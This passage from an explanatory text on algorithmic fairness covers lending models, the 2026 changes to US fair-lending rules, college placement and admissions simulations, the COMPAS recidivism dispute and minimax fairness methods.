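A group whose scores fall after one round of lending might still recover later. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, follow two groups through repeated rounds. They describe each group by the average repayment chance of its members, μ, which changes as follows:

next μ = β × (share approved) × (average chance among those approved) + ν × (share refused)

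In this model, β is slightly below 1 to reflect the damage done by defaults. Because ν is low, each refusal of credit lowers the group's average and does lasting harm.

A bank that plans ahead may lend at a loss for a while, but only to groups whose finances will improve enough to make later loans profitable. In one example, with β at 0.99 and ν at 0.2, all groups that start with an average repayment chance of at least 76% end up near 98%, while all those that start lower end up near 62%. Williams and Kolter prove that under any of a broad class of fairness rules, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and a single threshold for everyone, the two groups end up with the same average repayment chance wherever they start.

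Ending up equal is not the same as ending up well. Using the same credit-score data, Williams and Kolter simulated four policies for Black and white borrowers:

| Policy | Result over time |
|---|---|
| No fairness rule | White borrowers gain and Black borrowers stagnate |
| One threshold for both groups | The groups become equal, and both are worse off than under any other policy |
| Equal opportunity | Both groups gain |
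| Demographic parity | White borrowers lose at first, then both groups end up better off than they began |

Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier finding that demographic parity harms Black borrowers comes from what each model assumes about refusals. Under the formula for μ, approving someone raises the group's next average whenever that person's chance of repaying is above ν/β, which is about 20% with the example's values. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a borrower's break-even point is 67%. If a loan helps nearly everybody who gets one, a rule that leads to more lending will rarely do harm. The choice between these models depends on how badly a refusal hurts people, which neither team measured.

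The optimistic result also requires the bank to estimate repayment equally well in both groups. Williams and Kolter show that, in their own model, if the estimates are less reliable for one group, the groups never become equal even with fair thresholds, except in trivial cases such as approving everyone or nobody. They acknowledge that an earlier model led to a different conclusion about such errors.

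### When fairer lending pays for itself

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (November 2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo ask when a fairer policy is better for both the lender and applicants. They study a lender that minimises a weighted sum of its losses and a measure of unfairness. They then check whether a lender that gave fairness more weight would have done at least as well on both measures after the loans had changed people's scores.

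A lender expects neither profit nor loss from a first loan to an applicant exactly at its break-even point. If the applicant repays, their score rises, and the lender can expect a profit on the next loan. If they default, their score falls, and the lender can refuse the next application at no further cost. The first loan is therefore worth more to the lender than its own expected profit, and the same is true of loans to applicants slightly below the break-even point.

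This argument favors fairness rules that add loans, so Valdrighi and colleagues get different results for two measures of unfairness. The *egalitarian* measure is the gap between the groups' refusal rates, so limiting it is a balance requirement. The *Rawlsian* measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the higher of the two refusal rates, which applies the minimax idea to refusals instead of errors. A lender can reduce the egalitarian measure by refusing more people in the better-off group, but this doesn't reduce the Rawlsian measure.

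They tested both on the Federal Reserve's credit-score data, with 500,000 simulated applicants, 12% of them Black and 88% white. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, and each refusal lowered the applicant's score by 50 points.

- Under the Rawlsian measure, the lender lowered its threshold for Black applicants and kept the threshold for white applicants near 600. A modest weight on fairness reduced the lender's later losses.
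- Under the egalitarian measure, the threshold for white applicants rose as high as 700. The lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, so its later losses were smallest when it gave fairness no weight at all.

The size of the effect depended on how much repaying a loan helped the borrower. When repayment added 37.5 points, the best policies lowered the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 620 or below. When repayment added 150 points, they lowered it to about 550 or below.

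A loan that benefits the lender may not benefit the borrower. If a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, a loan leaves the applicant with a higher expected score than a refusal when the chance of repayment is above 44%. But between 44% and 67%, the borrower's score still falls on average, though by less than after a refusal.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found a problem with judging lenders by their accuracy. In one test, scores could never rise, and every default lowered a score by 150 points. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, it approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average chance of repaying then fell. The lender's accuracy still improved, because people who have defaulted are easier to refuse correctly. When the researchers counted only profits and losses on the loans made, the lender's results never improved. Counting only those loans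 is more realistic, since a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A performance-based test that counted errors after defaults had lowered people's scores could favor a policy that makes a group poorer and therefore more predictable.

### Why lenders can't simply use group membership

Most of the policies in these models use a different threshold for each group, which Liu and colleagues note may face legal challenges. The main US law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and several other characteristics. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, describe two legal doctrines developed under it. *Disparate treatment* means explicitly treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.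 *Disparate impact* means using a neutral policy that disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not the lender intended it.

The ban on disparate treatment is a serious obstacle to performance-based fairness. A lender with a separate model for each group would have to use an applicant's race or sex to decide which model applies. Even holding everyone to the same level of risk can require considering race. In the credit-score data, Black and white borrowers with the same score repaid at different rates, so a single cutoff sets a different standard of risk for each group. Correcting this means treating people with equal scores differently because of their race. Doctors can debate whether to make such a correction in a diabetes model, but a lender that makes it risks breaking the law. Using group labels only while training the model, as some minimax methods do, partly avoids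 the problem.

Many lenders don't know which groups their applicants belong to. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is mortgage lenders, who must collect and report race and gender. Other lenders may ask in order to test their own compliance, but Kumar and colleagues report that these lenders very rarely do, possibly because the results could help people sue them. Without such data, a lender can't calculate its error rate for each group or compare it with the best attainable rate. Federal regulators have sometimes estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses instead.

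Disparate impact is closer to a balance requirement. The person suing first shows that a particular policy had a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The lender can reply that the policy serves a legitimate business need, but the person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the lender refused to use. This last step resembles performance-based fairness in that a complaint succeeds by identifying a better available policy, although "better" here means a smaller disparity rather than fewer errors.

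Unequal approval rates alone are usually not enough to win a credit case, because higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants. The bank in the opening example approves B at half the rate of A, but it approves everyone above its line in both groups. Kumar and colleagues consider equal opportunity a close match for the case law because of this focus on qualified applicants. They think calibration fits less well because it reflects the idea that everybody deserves the most accurate test available, while disparate-impact law concerns how outcomes are distributed.

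### The 2026 change to federal rules

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, has rejected disparate-impact liability under ECOA. The change follows a 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). The CFPB proposed the rule on November 13, 2025, and published the final version on April 22, 2026, to take effect on July 21, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

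According to its page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB removed the "effects test", the regulation's reference to disparate impact, and stated that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, which now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate.

A third change affects special purpose credit programs, which lenders have used to extend credit to groups with a documented disadvantage. Lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. Under the alternative that Liu and colleagues propose, a bank accepts a limited loss of profit to help a particular group, and these programs were a possible legal way to do something similar.

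The law firm Husch Blackwell writes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator has taken this position on ECOA. It also reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB expects lenders to save on compliance, though it had no data to quantify the savings, and it thinks some consumers may get lower prices or faster decisions as a result. But according to GAO, the CFPB also acknowledged that other consumers may face weaker legal protection and greater barriers to credit.

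The Federal Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for enforcing ECOA, has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, August 2026).

Courts may still overturn the rule. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups challenged all three changes in federal court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs along with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second lawsuit against the rule. When the rule came out, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement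 Standards* that it was unclear whether courts would agree with the CFPB's interpretation. Kumar and colleagues noted in 2022 that the Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, but had not ruled on them under ECOA. Lower federal courts had consistently allowed them under ECOA since the 1980s.

Unless a court intervenes, federal regulators will not require a lender to justify unequal approval rates that result from a neutral model. The lender still may not use an applicant's race or sex in its decisions, even if that would make its predictions more accurate for every group.

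## College admissions: predicting well when places are scarce

A selective college has a fixed number of places, so admitting one applicant means turning away another. By contrast, a clinic can test every patient whose risk is high enough, and a bank can lend to every applicant it expects to repay. Most college applicants want a place regardless of what the college predicts about them.

Colleges also make predictions without this conflict, for example when they decide whether a new student should start in a college-level course or a remedial one. An accurate prediction helps the student either way, because a student who isn't ready may fail the college-level course, and one who is ready would waste time and tuition on the remedial course.

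### Placing students in courses

*A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) tested placement algorithms on 12,526 first-year students at seven community colleges in New York State. These colleges admit anyone who has finished high school, then use a standard test to place students in courses. The researchers used past students' records to estimate each new student's chance of getting at least a C in the first college-level course in math or English. The estimates combined test scores with high school grades and other details, such as years since graduation, but left out protected characteristics. Faculty set the minimum chance a student needed to be placed in that course, choosing levels that would keep pass rates the same. The researchers then randomly assigned students to placement by the test or by the algorithm, and told neither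 students nor teachers which method applied.

| Effect of the algorithm | Math | English |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose placement changed | 23% | 55% |
| Share of those changes that were to a higher-level course | 67% | 90% |
| Placement in a college-level course | up 6.6 points | up 32 points |
| Passing a college-level course in the first term | up 1.9 points | up 7 points |

Students placed by the algorithm passed 63% of the college-level credits they attempted, compared with 64% for the others. Students whom only the algorithm rated as ready passed at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than those whom only the test rated as ready.

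The algorithm moved more students into college-level courses in every group the researchers examined, and pass rates within groups barely changed. It narrowed most gaps between groups, but Hispanic students gained less in math placement than white students did. An auditor who looked only at that gap would count it against the algorithm, even though both groups gained. Bergman and colleagues also found that, among students who would do equally well in the college-level course, the test disadvantaged several under-represented groups far more than the algorithm did. This comparison resembles equal opportunity.

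Passing a course is not quite the same as benefiting from it. Bergman and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of students benefit from remedial math and 6% from remedial English. An algorithm that placed students where they would gain most would therefore send even more of them to college-level courses than one that placed them by their predicted chance of passing.

Every group could gain because the colleges were able to let more students into the college-level courses, but a college with a fixed number of places can't admit more students.

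### A simulated college

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, simulated a college that can admit half of its 100,000 applicants. A third of them belong to a target group, a racial group with fewer educational opportunities. The simulation generates each applicant's opportunities E, academic preparation M and test score T in turn:

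E = 1 + noise in the majority, or 0 + noise in the target group

M = E + noise

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + (E × M) + 7 × noise

The chance of graduating then depends on M and on whether the college admits the applicant. The admissions committee sees only race and test score. These equations give an average test score of 60 in the majority and 51 in the target group. An applicant with the majority's average preparation has a 73% chance of graduating if admitted and 62% if rejected, since rejected applicants can graduate elsewhere. For an applicant with the target group's average preparation, the chances are 50% if admitted and 38% if rejected.

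The committee wants graduates and also wants diversity, so the value it places on admitting an applicant is

u(x) = Pr(graduates if admitted | x) + λ if x is in the target group

where λ is zero or more. A committee with λ = ¼ would admit a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating ahead of a majority applicant with a 70% chance. Each value of λ has its own best policy, and together these policies form a *frontier*. At one end is the policy with the most graduates (λ = 0), and further along it the college admits more target-group students and has fewer graduates. Every policy on the frontier sets a minimum chance of graduating for each group and admits the applicants above it.

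If a policy is off the frontier, another policy would produce both more graduates and more diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues call the first policy strongly Pareto dominated. This compares the committee's two aims, whereas earlier sections compared results for two groups.

The formula for u(x) depends on an applicant's chance of graduating, not on how much admission raises that chance. In this model, the best-prepared applicants gain least from admission. Someone with M = 3 has a 95% chance of graduating if admitted and 92% if rejected. A college that wanted to raise the number of graduates in the whole population would rank applicants differently.

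### Five definitions, three of them about balance

The researchers tested five fairness definitions, and for each one they calculated the best policy that satisfied it.

| Definition | What must be equal | Balance requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds | The groups' admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not | Yes |
| Conditional principal fairness | The groups' admission rates among applicants who would have the same results if admitted and the same results if rejected, and who share certain chosen features | Yes |
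| Counterfactual predictive parity | The share of each group's rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted | Yes |
| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant's chance of admission, and the chance the same applicant would have had if their race had been different | No |
| Path-specific fairness | The same two chances, but counting only some of the ways in which race affects the decision | No |

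All five policies in the simulation were off the frontier. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that this happens for almost every population under every definition except counterfactual predictive parity, which needs a narrower proof.

None of the five definitions is performance-based. Three are balance requirements. The other two limit how race may influence a decision, so they are closer to the rule that doctors should leave race out of a diabetes model.

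### Why two of the definitions lead to a lottery

Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness had the most drastic effect. Each required the simulated college to admit every applicant with a 50% probability, regardless of their score.

Suppose the college admits everyone who scores above 58. If the majority applicants who scored 60 had belonged to the target group, some would have scored 57 and others 52, and the college would have rejected them. Both definitions require the chance of admission at a score of 60 to equal the average chance across these alternative scores.

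Suppose the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission has chance p. That chance must equal an average of chances in the other group. None of the chances in the average is above p, so they must all equal p. Since any alternative score is possible, everyone in the other group must have chance p. By the same argument in the opposite direction, everyone in the first group has chance p as well.

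A third of the students admitted by this lottery, about 16,700, would come from the target group. The college could admit the same number by taking the top-scoring half of each group. A rough calculation from the simulation's equations gives 31,000 graduates under the lottery and 38,000 if the college takes the top halves.

The lottery result depends on how race affects scores. If belonging to the target group lowered every score by the same number of points, the college could satisfy both definitions by lowering that group's cutoff by the same amount. In the simulation, the size of the effect depends on qualities the committee can't see, because the formula for T multiplies opportunities by preparation. Without that term, the effect would be constant and the college wouldn't need a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant effects to be rare in practice, which seems reasonable.

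The result also changes if the committee knows something about applicants that race doesn't affect. If it knew their ages, for example, it could admit them by age but would still have to ignore their scores.

### Equal admission rates

Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference*, used the same simulation to test two simpler balance requirements, demographic parity (which they call treatment parity) and *predictive parity*, which requires admitted students from each group to graduate at the same rate. One policy on the frontier satisfies demographic parity, but none satisfies predictive parity.

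The requirements favor different groups. The policy that produces the most graduates sets the same minimum chance of graduating for both groups. More majority applicants are far above that minimum, so admitted majority students graduate at a higher rate, which is another example of infra-marginality. To equalize the graduation rates, the college would have to raise the minimum for the target group or lower it for the majority. Either change would result in fewer target-group students and fewer graduates.

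Counterfactual predictive parity has a similar effect. Rejected applicants from the majority have, on average, a better chance of graduating than those from the target group, so the college can equalize the two averages only by rejecting stronger applicants from the target group.

Demographic parity instead increases the number of target-group students, which a committee with a positive λ already wants. To satisfy it, the committee admits the top half of each group.

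Counterfactual equalized odds fails for another reason. If the college fills all its places with the strongest applicants from each group, the only choice left is how many places go to the target group. That choice can satisfy one equality, but counterfactual equalized odds requires two, one among the applicants who would graduate and one among those who would not. A split that achieves one almost always breaks the other.

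The simulation is therefore weak evidence against balance requirements in general. But it also gives no special reason to choose demographic parity, which is just one point on the frontier. The best point for a committee depends on how much it values diversity.

Enouen and colleagues propose a more flexible test called "no worse off". A policy passes if the gap between groups' graduation rates is no wider than it would be if the college admitted nobody. Many policies on the frontier pass. However, the gap without the college may itself result from injustice, and in that case a policy achieves only a little by not widening it.

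US colleges couldn't legally adopt most of these policies for racial groups. As *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes, the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that colleges may not explicitly consider race in admissions, though they may consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. The same analysis could apply to economic or geographic diversity, which colleges may still pursue.

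### When one group is easier to predict

Performance-based fairness avoids the conflicts in the simulation, but it has a problem of its own when places are scarce.

Suppose a college has 100 places and 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 200 applicants would graduate if admitted. The college has detailed school records for A and much less detailed ones for B, so its predictions of who would graduate are more reliable for A.

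| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of graduating, top 100 applicants | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of graduating, other 900 applicants | 13% | 17% |

These predictions are calibrated. Suppose they are also as accurate for each group as the available records allow. If the college admits applicants in order of predicted success, all 100 places go to group A, although group B has just as many people who would graduate.

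If the college had room for everyone with at least a 45% chance, it would admit the top 100 from both groups. The thinner records would then harm group B much less.

| Rule for filling 100 places | Places for A | Places for B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by predicted success | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Equal opportunity | 38 | 62 | 61 |
| Lottery | 50 | 50 | 20 |

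Equal opportunity gives group B more than half the places, because the college has to admit more people from B to find the same share of those who would graduate. If the college knew nothing about individuals in B, so that each had a 20% chance of graduating, B would get 80 places and the college would have only 32 graduates.

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study the general problem. They note that such gaps in information arise in medicine, where hospitals have fuller medical histories for some demographic groups than for others, and in research funding, where funders know more about established researchers than about newly appointed ones. In one of their simulations, two groups of equal size compete for places that cover 1% of the population, and the group with the more widely spread predictions gets more than 80% of the places. That group also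 has a somewhat higher base rate, which explains part of the result.

In a second simulation, both groups had the same base rate, about 235 successes per 100,000 people, but the gap in information between them was much larger. There were again places for 1% of the population, or 1,000 per 100,000 people.

| Rule | Share of places for the better-predicted group | Successes found per 100,000 people |
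|---|---|---|
| Rank by predicted success | 100% | 16 |
| Proportional fairness | About 50% | 13 |
| Equal opportunity | Just over 25% | 11 |

In this simulation, requiring equal opportunity reduced the number of successes by nearly a third. In another, with places for 15% of the population and a different pattern of predictions, a similarly strict rule reduced it by only about 8%.

### Dividing the places

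The college in the example can meet the performance-based requirement for both groups at once in its predictions, but not in its admissions. Group A's best result is 80 graduates and group B's is 50, and reaching either result would take all 100 places.

Bachmat and Livni Navon suggest a compromise, which they call *achievable equal opportunity*. The college first works out how many graduates each group would produce if that group got every place. It then divides the places so that each group reaches the same fraction of its own maximum:

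(graduates from A) / (most possible from A) = (graduates from B) / (most possible from B)

In the example, each group gets 50 places and reaches half its maximum number of graduates, which is 40 for A and 25 for B. The rule draws on both families of requirement, since it measures each group against its own best result and then makes the fractions equal. It doesn't count future graduates whom the college can't identify, so a group the college knows little about can't end up with nearly all the places, as it can under equal opportunity. With m groups, the rule always produces at least 1/m as many graduates as ranking alone would, which is at least half as many when there are two groups.

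The other compromise is *proportional fairness*, which chooses the allocation that maximises

Σ (group's share of the population) × log(successes per member of the group)

With the logarithm, doubling one group's successes counts as much as doubling those of another group of the same size, however many each started with. A group with no successes would make the total infinitely low, so no group ends up with nothing if any of its members might succeed. For two groups of equal size, this rule also keeps at least half the successes. In the college example, it also divides the places 50–50.

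These rules allocate places using the existing predictions, but better records for B would remove the conflict. If they let the college identify 100 applicants in B with an 80% chance of graduating, it could divide the places equally and still expect 80 graduates. But a college that ranks by predicted success has no reason to collect those records, because it already fills every place with applicants who have an 80% chance. Under demographic parity, the same records would raise its expected number of graduates from 65 to 80. Hardt and colleagues' argument that balance requirements encourage decision-makers to collect better data is therefore stronger here than in diabetes screening.

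A college that admits only people from A also never learns how people from B would have done, so its predictions for B may stay poor. Bergman and colleagues measured this kind of problem in an experiment that placed students in college-level courses the test would have kept them out of. Using results only from students the old system let in nearly doubled the prediction error in English but made almost no difference in math.

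## Recidivism scores: equal errors against the smallest worst error

A defendant awaiting trial wants to be released whether or not the prediction about them is correct, just as a college applicant wants to be admitted. Judges in many US courts see a score that estimates the defendant's risk of *recidivism*, meaning committing another crime, and defendants with high scores are much more likely to stay in jail until trial. A false positive is then a person who loses their freedom although they would have committed no crime. Equal screening rates gave no diabetes patient a better decision, but equal false positive rates among defendants would share out a burden that all of them want to avoid. This makes recidivism prediction the strongest case for balance-based fairness.

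### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool made by Northpointe. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 using their criminal history, age, questionnaire answers and other details, but not race. In 2016, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

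| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision (share of higher scorers with a new arrest) | 63% | 59% |
| Total error | 36% | 33% |

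ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher score. Northpointe replied that a higher score meant about the same risk in both groups, and that unequal error rates naturally result from scoring groups with different distributions of risk. This last point is the infra-marginality argument from diabetes screening.

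ProPublica answered that Northpointe was looking at the tool from the perspective of its customers, who are mainly judges. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the score might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" but biased from the perspective of a defendant. A judge needs to know how often people with a score of 7 reoffend, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a 7.

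Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the defendant's complaint as a length of time. Suppose a high score raises the penalty from t_min to t_max. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is

(t_max − t_min) × (false positive rate in A − false positive rate in B)

If a high score adds a year in jail, the Broward County rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not. Criminal records explain only part of this gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

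*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica built its data set, which inflated the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts precision, which depends on the base rate, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not affect the central finding much.

### Why equal precision rules out equal error rates

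Both sides described the score correctly, and no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both of them. Take a group of n people with base rate p. Of the np people who reoffend, the score flags np × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. If precision is 60%, there are 40 false positives for every 60 correct flags, so the number of false positives is the number of correct flags times (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing by the n(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's formula for the false positive rate, FPR:

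FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, everything on the right is equal except p. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group, a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 325 | 260 |
| False positives | 217 | 173 |
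| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The gap in Broward County was even wider because COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended.

A similar result holds for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that three conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that the scores are calibrated in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

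The reason takes a few lines. Let s₁ be the average score of people who reoffend and s₀ the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀, which rearranges to

s₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − s₁)

If s₀ and s₁ are the same in both groups but p is not, the only solution is s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect, so allowing a small tolerance does not remove the conflict when the groups' base rates are far apart.

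How severe the conflict is depends on how accurate the score is. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for any score that is calibrated over the whole population:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it)

*Imbalance* means a weighted difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. *Miscalibration* means a weighted difference between the groups' actual outcomes among people with the same score. In the Broward County counts, Black defendants are 66% of those with a new arrest and 55% of the rest. A designer can't change that difference, only the squared error, and halving the squared error halves the sum of imbalance and miscalibration. A fairness method that leaves accuracy unchanged can reduce imbalance only by increasing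 miscalibration, and one that reduces accuracy increases the sum.

When Elzayn and Goldin ran standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, most reduced one kind of unfairness, increased the other and raised the total. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the equation, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each gap is small. But the equation still gives anyone who cares about balance a reason to want better predictions as well.

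Equalizing the score's error rates might not equalize the judge's decisions either. In the example from Paulus and Kent, a test had equal error rates, but a positive result meant a 50% risk in one group and about 63% in the other. A judge who detained people above 60% and could see which group they belonged to would detain people who tested positive in the second group but not in the first. Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, prove more generally that a score with nearly equal error rates will leave some rational decision-makers with a reason to treat the groups differently, unless base rates are nearly equal or the available information separates the outcomes perfectly.

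### What equal false positive rates would cost

Chouldechova notes that giving both groups in Broward County the same false positive rate while keeping precision equal would require raising the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ by using a different cutoff for each group.

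Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated the losses from doing that. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime among 3,377 defendants from the same county, then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants. In the table, "low risk" defendants are those who would have been released under a single threshold for everyone.

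| Rule | Low-risk share of detainees | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0% | None |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |

Under the single threshold, a court detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those who would not commit a violent crime, the rates are 32% and 14%. To equalize these rates, the court would have to detain white defendants at a level of risk at which it releases Black ones.

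This is a real loss, but it is not levelling down, because some people gain. Black defendants between the old threshold and the new one are released, which is what they want. White defendants lose, and so do the victims of the additional crimes, who aren't counted in any comparison of error rates between groups of defendants. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how to weigh these people's interests, which proving that equality reduces accuracy doesn't settle.

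A single threshold on calibrated scores does not guarantee fair treatment either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%, and the official detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the official detains only Black defendants.

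Comparing false positive rates reveals this immediately, because the rate is zero for white defendants and above zero for Black defendants. A performance-based test can also detect it if the test weighs the two kinds of error as a 30% threshold implies. But it would identify white defendants as the group whose outcomes could have been predicted better, and they have no reason to complain. So in a polar decision, the group with the worst predictions is not always the group that is harmed.

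### A game between a learner and a regulator

Minimax fairness targets the largest group error instead of the gap. Diana and colleagues compute a minimax model by simulating a game between two players. A learner trains models, and a regulator decides how much each group's errors count. With K groups, the game goes as follows:

1. The regulator gives each group g a weight λ_g, starting with the group's share of the population.
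2. The learner finds the model h in the class that minimises the weighted error, Σ λ_g × err_g(h).
3. The regulator multiplies each λ_g by exp(η × err_g(h)), where η is a small step size, so groups with more errors gain weight.
4. The players repeat the last two steps for T rounds.

The final predictor chooses one of the T models at random each time it makes a prediction.

An example with two predictors, P and Q, shows why the choice is random. P is wrong for 10% of group A and 30% of group B, while Q is wrong for 25% of A and 15% of B. The learner chooses P whenever A has more than half the weight. P has a higher error on B, so the regulator shifts weight to B until the learner switches to Q, which has a higher error on A. The gap between the groups is 20 points for P and 10 for Q, so one round of P shifts the weights about as far as two rounds of Q shift them back. In the long run, the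 learner chooses P a third of the time, and both groups have an error of 20%. Either predictor alone would have a worst error of at least 25%. In a court, however, two identical defendants could get different predictions because of the random choice.

Martinez and colleagues show how reweighting changes an individual prediction. With a sufficiently flexible model and unlimited data, the shared prediction for people with a given set of features is an average of the groups' true risks for those features, with each group weighted by λ_g and by how common the features are in it. Suppose people with a certain record have a 30% risk in A and a 60% risk in B, and the record is equally common in both. With equal weights, the shared prediction is 45%. If the regulator gives B twice A's weight, the prediction rises to 50%, which is closer to B's true risk and further from A's.

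Martinez and colleagues had also trained minimax models by repeatedly adjusting group weights, including one for photographs of skin lesions. The convergence proof by Diana and colleagues also shows how many rounds their game needs. Let m be the smallest worst-group error that any model in the class, or any random mixture of them, can achieve. With the weights scaled to sum to 1 in each round,

worst group error of the final predictor ≤ average weighted error over the T rounds + √(ln K / 2T) ≤ m + √(ln K / 2T)

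The left-hand inequality is a known property of the regulator's update rule, which over many rounds does nearly as well as putting all the weight on the worst-predicted group from the start. The right-hand inequality holds because the learner's weighted error is never higher than a minimax model's, and a weighted average of that model's group errors can't exceed the largest of them, m.

To get within ε of the best possible result, the players therefore need

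T = ln K / (2ε²)

rounds. With four groups and an allowance of one percentage point, that is about 6,900 rounds. With 400 groups it is about 30,000, so the number of groups matters much less than the precision required. The groups may overlap, and the finished model doesn't need to know which groups a person belongs to.

The proof assumes that the learner can find the best model for any set of weights. This is true for linear regression, where error means squared distance from the right answer. It is generally false for yes-or-no predictions, because no efficient method is known for finding the model with the fewest mistakes. For these predictions, Diana and colleagues train models on a smoother measure of error and describe the result as a principled heuristic.

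### Reaching equality from a minimax model

No group has a higher error under an exact minimax model than under an equal-error model from the same class, because the shared error of an equal-error model can't be below m. Martinez and colleagues conclude that a policymaker who insists on equality can start with the minimax model and add errors to the better-served groups until every group's error is m. This procedure clearly raises the error of those groups without lowering anyone else's. They leave it to the policymaker to decide whether to use it.

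Algorithms that search directly for equal errors do something similar, but less visibly. Diana and colleagues point out that these algorithms sometimes need to give a person's record a negative weight, which rewards the learner for predicting that person's outcome wrongly. Negative weights also make linear regression much harder to solve, so someone who wants equal errors may have to use a less suitable type of model. In the minimax game, by contrast, the regulator can lower a group's weight towards zero but never below it.

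### Bicycles, crime rates and COMPAS

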